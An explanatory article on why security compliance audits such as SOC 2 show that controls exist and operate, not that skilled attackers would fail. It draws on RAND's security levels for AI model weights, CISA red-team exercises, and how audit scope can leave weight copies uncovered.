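# Why security compliance audits show that controls exist, not that skilled attackers would fail

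## What does a security audit report certify?

In a security compliance audit, an outside assessor compares an organisation's security measures with a published set of requirements and reports the result. Companies that hold other people's data commission these audits mainly because their customers ask for them. A bank that wants to move its records to a cloud provider can rarely inspect the provider's systems itself, so it reads an assessor's report instead. The usual report in the United States is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created for service providers. Similar schemes exist for payment cards, government cloud services and security management in general.

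All of these schemes concern controls, which are measures meant to reduce security risks. Examples include multi-factor login and the quarterly check of who may use which system carried out by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Many controls involve no technology, such as background checks on new employees and written procedures for handling a break-in.

### From management's description to the auditor's opinion

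SOC 2 is an attestation audit, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on an organisation's own statement about its controls, measured against set criteria. Before engaging an auditor, management must settle the services and system the report will describe, the categories of criteria, the type of report, the period, and the treatment of suppliers, according to KPMG, one of the large audit firms. Management then writes a description of the system. The description in METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) covers the platform on which METR runs its AI evaluations, including the servers, software, staff, data, procedures and METR's security promises.

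Next, management signs a short assertion, made "to the best of our knowledge and belief", that the description is accurate and that the controls suit the criteria. A Type I report covers a single date, but a Type II report covers a period, so management also asserts that the controls worked throughout that period.

The auditor then gathers its own evidence by studying the system, considering where the description might be wrong, and examining whether each control, as designed, would serve its purpose. In a Type II engagement the auditor also tests whether the controls operated. ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), the report of a British hosting company for the year to July 2025, devotes about 120 of its 145 pages to the list of controls, tests and results, which gives an idea of the work involved.

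The auditor ends with an opinion. ANS's auditor concluded that, "in all material respects", the description was fair and the controls were suitably designed and had operated effectively. The opinion was favourable even though the tests found exceptions, which management responds to in an appendix. It also depends on ANS's cloud supplier, Microsoft Azure, and ANS's customers running the controls that ANS assumes on their side, and the auditor did not evaluate those controls.

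The most important phrase in these reports is "reasonable assurance", which accountants use to mean a high level of confidence short of certainty, with no percentage attached. The auditor seeks reasonable assurance that the controls gave reasonable assurance that the organisation met its commitments. This allows for error at two levels. An auditor can follow every rule of the profession and still miss a failed control, and controls that earn a favourable opinion can still fail to prevent a breach.

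### Security measured against the organisation's own promises

SOC 2 audits use the criteria in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). Management chooses which of these five categories the audit covers, and METR and ANS both chose security alone.

The security category has 33 "common criteria". Seventeen of them are principles from COSO, an internal control framework that a committee of accounting and finance associations wrote for companies of every kind. These principles cover such things as integrity, board oversight, reporting lines and staff competence, and would look familiar to someone who audits financial controls. The other 16 cover access to systems and buildings, system operations, changes to systems, and risks from disruption and vendors.

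Many SOC 2 criteria include the words "to meet the entity's objectives", so the level of security they require depends on the organisation. Criterion CC6.4, for example, requires an organisation to restrict physical access to places such as data centres to authorised personnel, to meet its objectives. AICPA explains that in a SOC 2 engagement, these objectives are the organisation's commitments to its customers and its system requirements. Management makes the commitments in contracts, service agreements or public statements. The system requirements describe how the system should function so that the organisation can keep those commitments and comply with the law and industry guidelines.

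METR, for example, commits to using intrusion detection, scanning regularly for vulnerabilities, commissioning penetration tests (in which hired testers try to break in), encrypting customer data and having procedures for incidents. Most of these commitments are themselves controls, so an opinion that METR's controls suit its commitments is close to an opinion that METR has arranged to do what it promised. Customers have good reason to want an outsider to confirm this, but it is a much weaker claim than that METR is secure.

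AICPA's definition of a commitment would allow a company to promise in writing to keep a particular asset from a particular kind of attacker. Its auditor would then have to find evidence for that. Neither METR's nor ANS's list of principal commitments includes such a promise.

Each criterion has "points of focus", which describe what meeting it usually involves. For the criterion on competent staff, they include job candidates' backgrounds, technical skills, training and succession planning. The points are guidance, so management may adapt them or choose others, and AICPA says that using the criteria "does not require an assessment of whether each point of focus is addressed". Two organisations can therefore satisfy the same criterion with rather different controls.

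That wording is from the 2020 edition. AICPA's 2022 revision added and changed points of focus but did not change the criteria, according to Colby's *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023). METR's auditor used the revised edition and still measured the controls against METR's "service commitments and system requirements". The points of focus are optional but seem to matter in practice. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) warned that service organisations might have to change their controls and disclosures. According to Secureframe, which sells compliance software, a proposed new edition would cut the criteria across all five categories from 61 to 50 and, if AICPA finalises it, would apply to engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027.

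### ISO 27001, PCI DSS and FedRAMP

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation assesses its own risks, chooses controls to treat them and justifies its choices in writing. An accredited body then audits this management system and issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly check-ups. A SOC 2 audit produces an auditor's opinion rather than a certificate, so the phrase "SOC 2 certified" is strictly speaking incorrect.

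PCI DSS is the payment card industry's standard for any business that stores, processes or transmits card data. It is much more prescriptive than SOC 2 or ISO 27001, and even specifies how often a business must scan its network and commission a penetration test. Large merchants usually have a qualified assessor write a yearly report on compliance, while many smaller ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

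FedRAMP is the US government programme that assesses and monitors cloud services used by federal agencies. Under its long-standing authorisation process, a provider implements a baseline of controls from a government catalogue, and the baseline is larger where a breach would do more harm. An independent assessor tests the controls before an agency authorises the service, and the provider keeps reporting on its security between assessments.

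### Presence, operation and resistance

People who call an audited company secure often confuse three different claims. Suppose a company reviews access rights every quarter. The claim of presence is that the review exists, with a written procedure and a person responsible for it. The claim of operation is that the reviews took place in all four quarters and that staff closed the accounts that no longer belonged. The claim of resistance is that a given attacker would fail against the whole system. An intruder who has stolen a current employee's login can go unnoticed in all four reviews, because the reviewer sees an account that ought to be there.

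A SOC 2 Type I opinion covers whether controls exist and are suitably designed. METR's auditor concluded only that the design would serve METR's commitments "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". A Type II opinion also covers whether the controls operated effectively. Neither METR's opinion nor ANS's describes an attacker, so neither contains a claim about resisting attack that could be assessed.

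Security controls that are suitably designed and work as intended do stop some attackers. The AICPA defines security as protection against unauthorised access and disclosure, and it counts theft of information among the things that security controls prevent or detect. A multi-factor login that operates all year will stop a great many people who have bought a stolen password. But concluding that a working control would stop a particular attacker requires an assumption about what that attacker can do. A SOC 2 report leaves the reader to supply that assumption, and one that is true of a petty thief may be false of an intelligence service.

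Both SOC 2 reports have a passage headed "Inherent Limitations", where the auditors list "the possibility of human error and the circumvention of controls". Attackers try to circumvent controls, so this caveat covers the event that most customers worry about. ANS's auditor adds that controls "may not always operate effectively", and both auditors caution against projecting their conclusions into the future. They also restrict each report to readers who understand, among other things, "internal control and its limitations".

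### Model weights and RAND's scale of attackers

A security audit report doesn't certify that skilled attackers would fail, and how much that matters depends on who is likely to attack. A firm that mostly faces opportunists may need little more than working controls. AI companies are in a different position because anyone who copies their model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, can run the model.

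*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want them. Weights are the product of all the expensive parts of AI development, including the data, algorithms and computing power. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these development costs and needs only the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The developer's usage restrictions and monitoring no longer apply to the stolen copy.

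States have a clear reason to steal model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, says a stolen weight file confers "immediate, deployable capability", which the new owner can run and adapt without doing its own research. RAND's 2024 report suggested that future models might matter to national security, and gave cybersecurity and biotechnology as examples of areas where misuse could do harm. It also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

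The 2024 report introduced the scale that people now use to discuss how well an AI company protects its weights. The scale sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by people, time, money and existing infrastructure. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the class of attacker that a system at that level should withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the classes and levels and extended them from weights to research know-how.

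| Attacker class | Effort roughly comparable to | Examples | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders with less money but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart them |
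| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them |

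The step from OC3 to OC4 matters most for audits. An OC4 operation has ten times the money and people of an OC3 operation, as well as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimated that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 attackers also have infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. They used the experts' judgments to score how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. They then placed defences against each method at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for it. They judged eight methods probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but probably feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company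 that plans only for criminals and its own staff could run all its controls perfectly and have none against those eight. The scores are rounded expert opinion, and the experts disagreed much more about state attackers than about amateurs and criminals.

RAND's security levels are claims about resistance to attack, which a SOC 2 opinion does not make. But RAND also gave each level a benchmark, a list of measures it estimated to be the minimum for that level, and an assessor could check that those measures are present, as in an ordinary audit. Compliance with FedRAMP's High baseline is only one of dozens of entries in the SL4 benchmark, which also includes hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store, staged attempts to steal the weights, and four independent layers of security. RAND wrote that its benchmarks "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and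 it called judging which real systems conform to a level "challenging and even controversial". It considered SL5 out of reach for the time being, and a standard for that level followed only in 2026.

The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about fundamentals for SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

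## How does testing a control differ from testing an attack?

A SOC 2 auditor checks a list of controls one at a time, comparing the organisation's description of each control with evidence of what happened and recording the result. An attacker begins with something worth stealing and looks for any series of steps that leads to it. Those steps may cross several systems and need not break any control on the auditor's list.

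### What the auditor's tests can reveal

Auditors test controls in four main ways: inquiry, observation, inspection and re-performance. The quarterly review of access rights shows what each can do.

Inquiry means asking the staff responsible how they carry out the review. Their answers show whether anyone knows the procedure, and sometimes reveal problems that no document records. But people often describe what they ought to do, so under professional standards an auditor can't conclude from inquiry alone that a control operated. Observation means watching someone do the review, which shows that they can do it on that day with an auditor present.

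Inspection means reading records, such as account lists, sign-offs and requests to close old accounts. Unlike observation, it can cover a whole year, although auditors usually look at a sample. A signature on a list doesn't prove that the signer read it.

Re-performance is the most demanding of the four. The auditor compares the same list of accounts with the current staff list and checks whether the reviewer's result was right. This catches a reviewer who signs without looking. But the auditor repeats the control as the organisation designed it, so if the review covers only employees' accounts, even a perfect repeat will miss a forgotten account used by software.

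None of these procedures involves trying to break in. A penetration test does, but SOC 2 does not require one. The criteria mention penetration testing as an example in a point of focus under CC4.1, the criterion on evaluating whether controls are present and functioning. Points of focus are optional, so management can use other kinds of evaluation instead. An organisation can also commit to penetration tests, as METR did when it promised them to its customers, which gave its auditor a reason to look for a control to fulfil that promise. The auditor would then normally check that the tests take place and that someone deals with the findings, but this does not establish how skilled the testers were.

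### Five working controls and an open route

Suppose a company runs a public website in one part of its network and keeps customers' records in another. It has five controls:

- A firewall between the two parts blocks every connection that is not on an approved list.
- Staff need a second factor to log in.
- Managers review all accounts each quarter.
- Engineers install critical patches within 30 days.
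- A monitoring system flags unusual logins, and an analyst investigates them.

The auditor tests all five and finds no exceptions.

The company also has a backup program that copies files from every server at night. It logs in through a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. The firewall allows the program's traffic because backups are on the approved list. The account has no second factor, since a program can't answer a prompt on a phone and the rule covers only staff. A manager approves the account every quarter because the company needs backups.

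An attacker breaks into the web server through a flaw made public ten days earlier, well within the 30 days the engineers have to fix it. The backup account's password is in a settings file on that server. The attacker waits for the nightly backup, logs in to the records server with the backup account and copies everything. The login looks like the usual nightly one, so the monitoring system flags nothing, and all five controls have worked as described.

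To spot the problem, an auditor would have had to connect an approved firewall rule, an exemption from the login rule and a settings file. The first two belong to separate tests and the third to none. A perceptive auditor might still have done it, because the opinion also covers the design of controls, and EY notes that the 2022 points of focus name service accounts among the types of access to consider. An attacker who wants the records has a strong reason to look for that connection.

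### The arithmetic of many routes

A company can keep each route to its data fairly secure and still be likely to have one open. Suppose there are 50 routes, each with a 2% chance of being open, and suppose they are independent, so that the state of one tells you nothing about the others. Each route has a 98% chance of being closed. The chance that all 50 are closed is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. The chance that at least one is open is therefore

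1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

To get the 64% down to 5%, the company would have to cut the chance for each route from 2% to about 0.1%. The 64% illustrates how quickly small chances add up. It is not an estimate for any real company, because the inputs are invented.

The figure also depends heavily on the assumption that the routes are independent of each other, which is unrealistic. The same overworked team may patch every server, and one stolen password may open 20 routes at once. The chance of an open route would be only 2% if all 50 always opened and closed together, and 100% if no two could be open at once.

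A more plausible case lies in between. Suppose nine in ten companies are well run, with a 1% chance that each route is open, and one in ten is badly run, with an 11% chance for each. The average is still 2%, but the chance that a randomly chosen company has at least one open route falls from 64% to about 46%. That chance is 39% for a well-run company and over 99% for a badly run one.

Audits are more informative when failures share causes such as poor management. If failures were fully independent, a customer could infer nothing about a 41st control from 40 passes. With shared causes, an auditor who finds many failed controls learns something about the routes that nobody tested, and a clean report is some evidence of a well-run company. In this example, though, a well-run company still has an open route 39% of the time.

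The attacker also has to find the open route. Under the original assumptions, someone who knows how to try only five of the 50 routes has about a 10% chance that one of those five is open. More capable attackers know more routes, but automation may narrow that gap. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has warned that AI attack tools increase "the variety of attack paths pursued", though not the underlying techniques.

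Defenders do have one advantage, because most routes take several steps and the attacker must complete all of them. If a route has three independent steps and each is open 27% of the time, the whole route is open only about 2% of the time. The backup account in the example was dangerous because it let an attacker skip several steps.

### What CISA's red teams found

CISA runs exercises in which a red team, a group of testers who imitate a real adversary, attacks an organisation while a few trusted insiders know about it. CISA (2023) described a 2022 exercise at a large critical-infrastructure organisation. In July 2024, CISA published the results of a 2023 exercise against a federal civilian agency, and that November its *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) described an exercise at another critical-infrastructure organisation.

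The latest advisory, from August 2026, covers a water utility and a government services organisation. CISA tested them at the same time with nearly identical methods, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026).

| Organisation | Design of the exercise | How long the team went unnoticed | Compliance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, 2022 | Three months, at its own request | Throughout, even when the team tried to provoke a response | Not public |
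| Federal civilian agency, 2023 | No notice; five months of attack, then three of work with the defenders | All five months of the attack | Federal information security law, with a yearly independent evaluation |
| Critical infrastructure, published November 2024 | About three months, at its own request | Until CISA reported the flaw it had used; most Windows activity went unnoticed even then | Not public |
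| Government services, published August 2026 | Simulated attack, at its own request | Throughout | Not public |
| Water utility, published August 2026 | Same methods, at its own request | Staff contained the first intrusion within about 20 minutes | Federal duty to assess its own risks, if it serves more than 3,300 people |

#### The federal agency

The exercise at the federal agency comes closest to the worked example. The team got in through a web server that the agency had failed to patch for three months. In old backup files, it found a scrambled password and quickly cracked it. The password gave the team access to much of a group of servers running the Solaris operating system, but not to those where someone had since changed it.

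The team then noticed a vulnerability scanner, a security control that was running on schedule. It logged in to each server through a service account, and a small error in how it ran commands let the team capture the account's password, which gave full control of every server in the group.

The team entered the agency's Windows network separately, by phishing. It found a list of passwords that a former employee had left on an open file share. The agency's identity management system blocked common ways of reusing stolen credentials, but it did not cover two powerful accounts on the list, whose passwords were more than eight years old. The team eventually gained control of the whole Windows domain, the set of computers that share one login system.

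From there it crossed into another government organisation through a connection between the two networks. CISA wrote that such routes are "rarely identified or tested in regular assessments or audits", because of network ownership, legal agreements and a lack of visibility into suppliers.

One of the team's tools malfunctioned and sent 8 GB of traffic in one afternoon, but the agency's security tools did not flag it as unusual. Some system administrators noticed odd behaviour and looked into it for weeks, but the security operations centre, which watches for attacks, didn't know about their investigation.

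#### The critical-infrastructure organisations

In the exercise published in November 2024, several controls worked. A security product that the team had not known about stopped the team's phishing attack and raised an alert, but nobody read the alert. The team could not crack any of the 115 service-account passwords it targeted, and it never found a way to reach the industrial equipment.

The entry point was a web server running outdated software. The organisation's security staff had warned about the software, but management had accepted the risk. The organisation later added a web application firewall to compensate, but left it in monitoring mode, so it blocked nothing. If an auditor had asked whether the organisation had such a firewall, it could have truthfully said yes.

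The server also held a web shell, a hidden page for running commands remotely, which an outside tester had probably left during an earlier flaw-reporting programme. The team used the server to reach a shared drive with 61 private login keys, and controlled the Windows domain about two weeks after getting in.

CISA considered the entry point serious enough to report immediately. The defenders then hunted for intruders, and over several weeks reduced the team's access to four machines. Eventually the team and the trusted insiders agreed that the defenders should only watch, so that the exercise could continue.

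The team also staged 13 events to provoke a response. When it created new administrator accounts, no alert appeared because the alert existed but was switched off. When it tried to send out 1 GB of mock sensitive data, a filter probably blocked the transfer. The team then sent the same data in 100 MB blocks, and it went through. A tester who tried only the 1 GB transfer would have counted the filter as working.

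The 2022 organisation had what CISA called a "mature cyber posture", but two of its security measures helped the attackers. An administrator kept credentials in a password manager, as security guidance generally advises, and the team read them after taking the decryption key from the computer's memory. The team also took full control of workstations through the central software the organisation used to manage staff devices. A request for a second login factor kept the team out of one of its two target systems. The team had a plan for the other but ran out of time.

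#### The two organisations tested in 2026

The two organisations in the 2026 advisory responded differently. At the water utility, staff detected each malicious file from the phishing emails as it ran and isolated the affected workstations, as a security executive explained in IT Pro's *The perfect SOC*. At the government organisation, staff closed one alert as a false alarm because nobody could work out who owned the server. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the organisation learned of the breach only when CISA told it.

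Another security specialist told IT Pro that both organisations had triggered similar alerts and that the difference "had nothing to do with tools or maturity". If so, an auditor who checked only whether each organisation had monitoring would have recorded the same result for both.

CISA eventually took over the domain at both organisations, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*. At the water utility, it did so only after the exercise moved to an "assume-breach" scenario, in which testers start from inside as if an earlier attack had succeeded. The utility had stopped the first intrusion, so it would be unfair to call the two equally compromised.

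#### How far this evidence goes

These exercises provide limited evidence about audits. Only the federal agency was clearly subject to regular outside evaluation, which the law requires every year, and CISA did not publish those results alongside its own findings. CISA did not name the other organisations, and US security rules vary by sector, so outsiders cannot tell which rules most of them had to follow. If the water utility was large enough to have a federal duty, that duty was to assess its own risks and certify that it had done so.

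Many of the weaknesses were also ordinary control failures. A good audit could have caught a server left unpatched for three months or a password unchanged for eight years. The exercises therefore don't cleanly show attackers beating a full set of working controls. They also aren't a random sample, since four of the five organisations asked for the test. Still, the results don't seem to be flukes. CISA wrote that gaining access to the system that manages Windows logins is "not unusual" in most of its red-team engagements.

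The exercises are much better evidence about how attackers work. In each of the three that CISA described in detail, the team combined weaknesses from different parts of the organisation, and some of the steps used security tools or leftovers from a security test. An auditor who tests the scanner, the password manager and the device software separately could reasonably pass each of them.

### The auditors' reply

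Auditors can answer that they never claimed to measure resistance to attack, and the wording of their reports supports this. Criticizing a SOC 2 report for not predicting the result of a red-team exercise is a bit like criticizing a financial audit for not predicting next year's profits.

The reports' stated purpose is slightly more ambitious, though. EY says they are meant to help customers judge whether a provider's controls appropriately address the risks to its commitments. If a provider has promised to encrypt customers' data and detect intruders, a capable thief is one of those risks. The customer, not the auditor, makes that judgment, using the evidence the auditor supplies.

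Many customers don't seem to distinguish between testing a control and testing an attack. In *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, security executive Lenny Zeltser writes that SOC 2 became a checkbox in supplier questionnaires and calls for bids, and that many companies now aim to pass a yes-or-no test. He bases this on what he and his colleagues see and offers no survey of buyers, but his account fits the incentives. A purchasing department with hundreds of suppliers can check whether each has a report far more easily than it can read 145 pages about each one.

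Auditors had the same problem with SAS 70, an earlier standard. AICPA issued it in 1992 so that auditors could report on service providers' controls that might affect their customers' financial statements. Companies began to use it as proof of security, and some advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although it was neither a certification nor a security standard. According to Zeltser, the research firm Gartner called the misuse "deceptive and harmful", and an auditor who had led over 500 of these audits said that the industry was using SAS 70 for something it was never built for. Auditors can say nearly the same about SOC 2 today. AICPA responded to the earlier misuse by replacing SAS 70 with new reports, including SOC 2, which has set criteria for security.

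A SOC 2 report is roughly adequate as a minimum requirement for weeding out suppliers without working controls. It is much less reassuring to a buyer worried about a skilled attacker. The auditor has declined to judge whether such an attacker would fail, though the buyer may assume otherwise, and nobody will have judged it unless someone commissions a different kind of test.

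## Who decides what the audit covers?

The organisation under audit mostly decides what the audit covers. A SOC 2 opinion applies to one system, and management writes the description of that system. The audit does not test systems, sites, people or data outside its scope, however valuable they are. This matters a great deal for model weights, because a developer may keep copies in places that its customers never touch and the audit may not cover.

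### How an organisation draws the boundary

According to AICPA, its SOC 2 criteria can apply to a whole company, a division, a single function or a particular type of information. Management chooses among these and also chooses the categories. In Google's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3 Report* (2019), a public report on Google Cloud, management accepts responsibility for "describing the boundaries of the System". METR's management had the same task.

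METR limited its security audit to the platform on which it runs AI evaluations, including the tools for deploying code, storing passwords and keys, and raising alerts. It excluded "developer sandboxes and non-production accounts", roughly the places where staff try things out, and anything that supports the service only indirectly.

The auditor has some say in what the audit covers. The auditor's opinion covers whether the company's description of its service meets AICPA's standards, so a company that left out its main customer database would risk an unfavourable opinion. But an accurate description of a small system is acceptable. METR's auditor warns that a description written for many readers may omit things that a particular reader considers important.

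An organisation seeking an ISO 27001 certificate writes a scope statement, which sets out the parts of the organisation its security management covers. It also writes a Statement of Applicability, in which it justifies its choice of controls and explains why it left out any control on the standard's reference list. For example, a company without offices could justify leaving out controls on office entry.

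An ISO 27001 certificate means little without its scope and Statement of Applicability. One that Google held in January 2024, from the certification body EY CertifyPoint (2024), applied only to the "assets, services and locations" in its scope section, and only with regard to a Statement of Applicability dated 11 August 2023. Google has several ISO 27001 certificates, so saying that Google is certified does not specify which part of Google is covered.

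PCI DSS gives a business less freedom to choose the scope, because it must include every system that handles card data and any system that connects to those or could affect their security. The business must confirm the scope at least once a year. It can shrink the scope by keeping card data on fewer systems and separating them from the rest of its network, which also makes the data harder to steal.

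The scope of an audit can be narrow. OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, where the company posts its compliance documents, lists PCI DSS compliance for the components of ChatGPT that support payments. That scope is right for protecting card numbers, but it doesn't cover model weights.

### Suppliers and customers

Almost every audited service depends on suppliers, whose controls a SOC 2 audit can either leave out or include. Under the carve-out method, the report identifies the supplier and its service, but the auditor doesn't examine the supplier's controls. Under the inclusive method, the report also describes the supplier's relevant controls, and the auditor tests them along with the organisation's own. For this, the supplier has to cooperate and provide its own written assertion. A small company is unlikely to get that from a cloud provider with a vast number of customers, and METR and ANS both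 carved out their cloud providers.

The organisation then has to state what it assumes the supplier does. Accountants call these assumptions complementary subservice organisation controls. In its report, METR assumes that its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), physically secures its data centres and destroys old hardware. The auditor's opinion holds only if AWS did both.

A report may also assume that customers do certain things, such as removing the accounts of people who leave. These are called complementary user entity controls, and the auditor doesn't test them either. In a report on one of its API management services, Google (2023) needed such controls to meet its commitments, and its auditor said it had "not evaluated" their design or operation. METR assumes no customer controls.

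METR's two assumptions about AWS seem incomplete. METR also uses AWS for databases, permissions and logs, and it rents virtual machines on hardware that AWS may share among many customers. It therefore relies on AWS to keep those customers apart, which neither assumption covers. AWS very probably does so, and METR reviews AWS's SOC 2 report every year, but METR's own report doesn't explicitly mention this dependence.

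METR's description lists 11 other products it uses, such as Auth0 for managing logins, but METR treats only AWS as a subservice organisation. SOC 2 reserves that treatment for suppliers whose controls the organisation needs to meet its commitments, and management makes the initial judgment about which suppliers qualify. An intruder at a login provider might be able to impersonate its customers' staff. The report shows that METR uses Auth0, but not which of Auth0's controls METR depends on.

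### A gap between two clean reports

Suppose a company stores files with a cloud provider, and both have favourable SOC 2 reports. The provider's auditor tested that the storage service enforces whatever access settings a customer chooses, and the report assumes that customers choose sensible ones. The company's auditor checked the settings in the company's product account and excluded the provider's controls. An engineer then copies a customer file into a test account and leaves it open to the internet, where anyone can download it. Both reports are still accurate, because the storage service works as described, the product account's settings are correct, and neither audit checked the test account.

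Cloud providers try to make the division of work clear. AWS has a SOC 2 report on its own controls, and providers sometimes publish tables of who is responsible for what. Google's *PCI 3DS Responsibility* (2024) concerns a standard for systems that check a cardholder's identity during online purchases. Google handles some of the controls, and customers must implement those that apply to them and produce their own evidence of compliance. This works well if the customer knows about every system it runs, but it doesn't help with a system that an employee set up privately.

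METR (2026) reported a problem of this kind. In March 2026, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from AWS, which held a key to METR's account for using public AI models. The researcher had put the server behind a Google login, but the app, written largely by AI, had a flaw that silently switched the login off. For several days anyone on the internet could reach the server. An attacker found it, asked an agent for the key, and used the key for three weeks. The stolen usage would have been worth about $600,000, although the model's developer had given METR the credits for free.

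The server was almost certainly outside the boundary of METR's SOC 2 report, though METR doesn't say either way. It was a personal machine, and the report excludes even METR's own sandboxes. Nothing in the incident suggests that AWS's data centres were insecure or that the audited platform failed. METR believes the attacker reached no sensitive information. It has since tightened its rules on putting METR credentials on outside infrastructure and now requires a security review before researchers deploy public apps.

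A second incident, in May, shows that sensitive data can also end up in the wrong place. METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public website. The database was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some data from sensitive ones. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that attackers had exploited it. If an organisation defines its scope by listing places, as METR did, the audit may miss sensitive data that has moved elsewhere.

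### One set of weights in five places

Consider a fictional AI developer that sells access to its model through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests. It has a favourable SOC 2 Type II report on the "API platform". The weights are in five places:

| Place | Why a copy is there | Position in the SOC 2 report |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | The developer creates the weights there and saves a copy every few hours | Absent |
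| Research storage | Researchers keep old and experimental versions | Absent |
| Rented inference servers | The servers use the weights to answer customers' requests | Inside for the developer's own logins and settings; carved out for the cloud supplier's hardware and staff |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator tests the model before release | Absent |
| Staff machines | A researcher copied a version to investigate a bug | Absent; the report covers only the API team's laptops |

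Even if the auditor does an excellent job on the inference servers, a thief could still take the same weights from any of the other four places. Omitting a system from the report is worse for the reader than carving it out. A carved-out supplier appears in the report, so a careful customer knows to ask for that supplier's own report. The research storage doesn't appear anywhere, so a customer who has never heard of it won't ask about it.

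When a developer sends model weights to an evaluator, both may have clean SOC 2 reports. But the developer's report doesn't cover the transfer, and the evaluator's may not cover whether anyone deleted the weights afterwards.

The report provides some indirect evidence about systems outside the audit's scope. If researchers log in through the same system as the API team, and the company runs background checks on everyone, the auditor has tested a few controls that also protect the training cluster. Such overlap is common in small companies. But the report doesn't show who can read the files in research storage.

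The developer could correct the scope without waiting for new rules. AICPA's criteria can apply to a particular type of information, and their confidentiality category can include trade secrets and intellectual property. An auditor could therefore examine the controls over model weights wherever the weights are, much as a PCI DSS assessor follows card data. The report still wouldn't show that a skilled attacker would fail, but it would at least cover the weights.

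The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tells auditors in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (June 2026) to confirm that a developer's outside audits cover its training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. It also asks them to verify measures against model theft through APIs. The guidance is useful as a list of questions, but it can't make a developer widen the scope of its SOC 2 report.

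### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists eight products for businesses and institutions. Six of them, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API platform and the coding assistant Codex, are in scope for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, a related privacy standard. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents, are in scope for two of the three. According to OpenAI's trust portal, the latest SOC 2 report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy for the period from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026.

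Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 on a support page about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, but gives no audit period there. According to a Carahsoft sheet (2026) on the Texas state certification that Claude received on 9 April 2026, all processing for the API takes place in Anthropic's "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment".

Google Cloud (2026) publishes a longer list, last modified on 16 July. It shows well over a hundred services in scope for Google's SOC reports and ISO 27001 certification, including Gmail, the Gemini app and Generative AI on Vertex AI, which gives businesses access to AI models. The list also marks the services covered by Google's penetration testing report. The Gemini app is marked, but Generative AI on Vertex AI is not, though it may have been tested separately. At least one of Google's ISO 27001 certificates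 runs until 14 May 2027, according to EY CertifyPoint (2025).

None of these public lists includes a training system or model weights, and Google's doesn't include Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini. Because the lists name products and services, a training cluster might be in an auditor's scope without appearing on them. Some weights are very probably inside the audited systems too, because a server needs them to answer requests, but that doesn't show whether any auditor tested the controls on copying them.

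The full SOC 2 reports are confidential. OpenAI makes its report available to authenticated users of its portal, Anthropic takes requests through its own portal, and customers can request Google's, according to Google Cloud's *SOC 2*. The public therefore doesn't know where the three companies drew their system boundaries, which suppliers they carved out, what they assumed about customers, or whether the auditors found exceptions in the controls around weights. One or more of the reports may cover weights thoroughly, or none may.

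A SOC 3 report could narrow this gap a little. It is public and has the same scope as the related SOC 2, according to Google Cloud's *SOC 3*, but it leaves out the auditor's detailed tests and results. Google issues SOC 3 reports, but OpenAI's product matrix and Anthropic's list of credentials don't include one.

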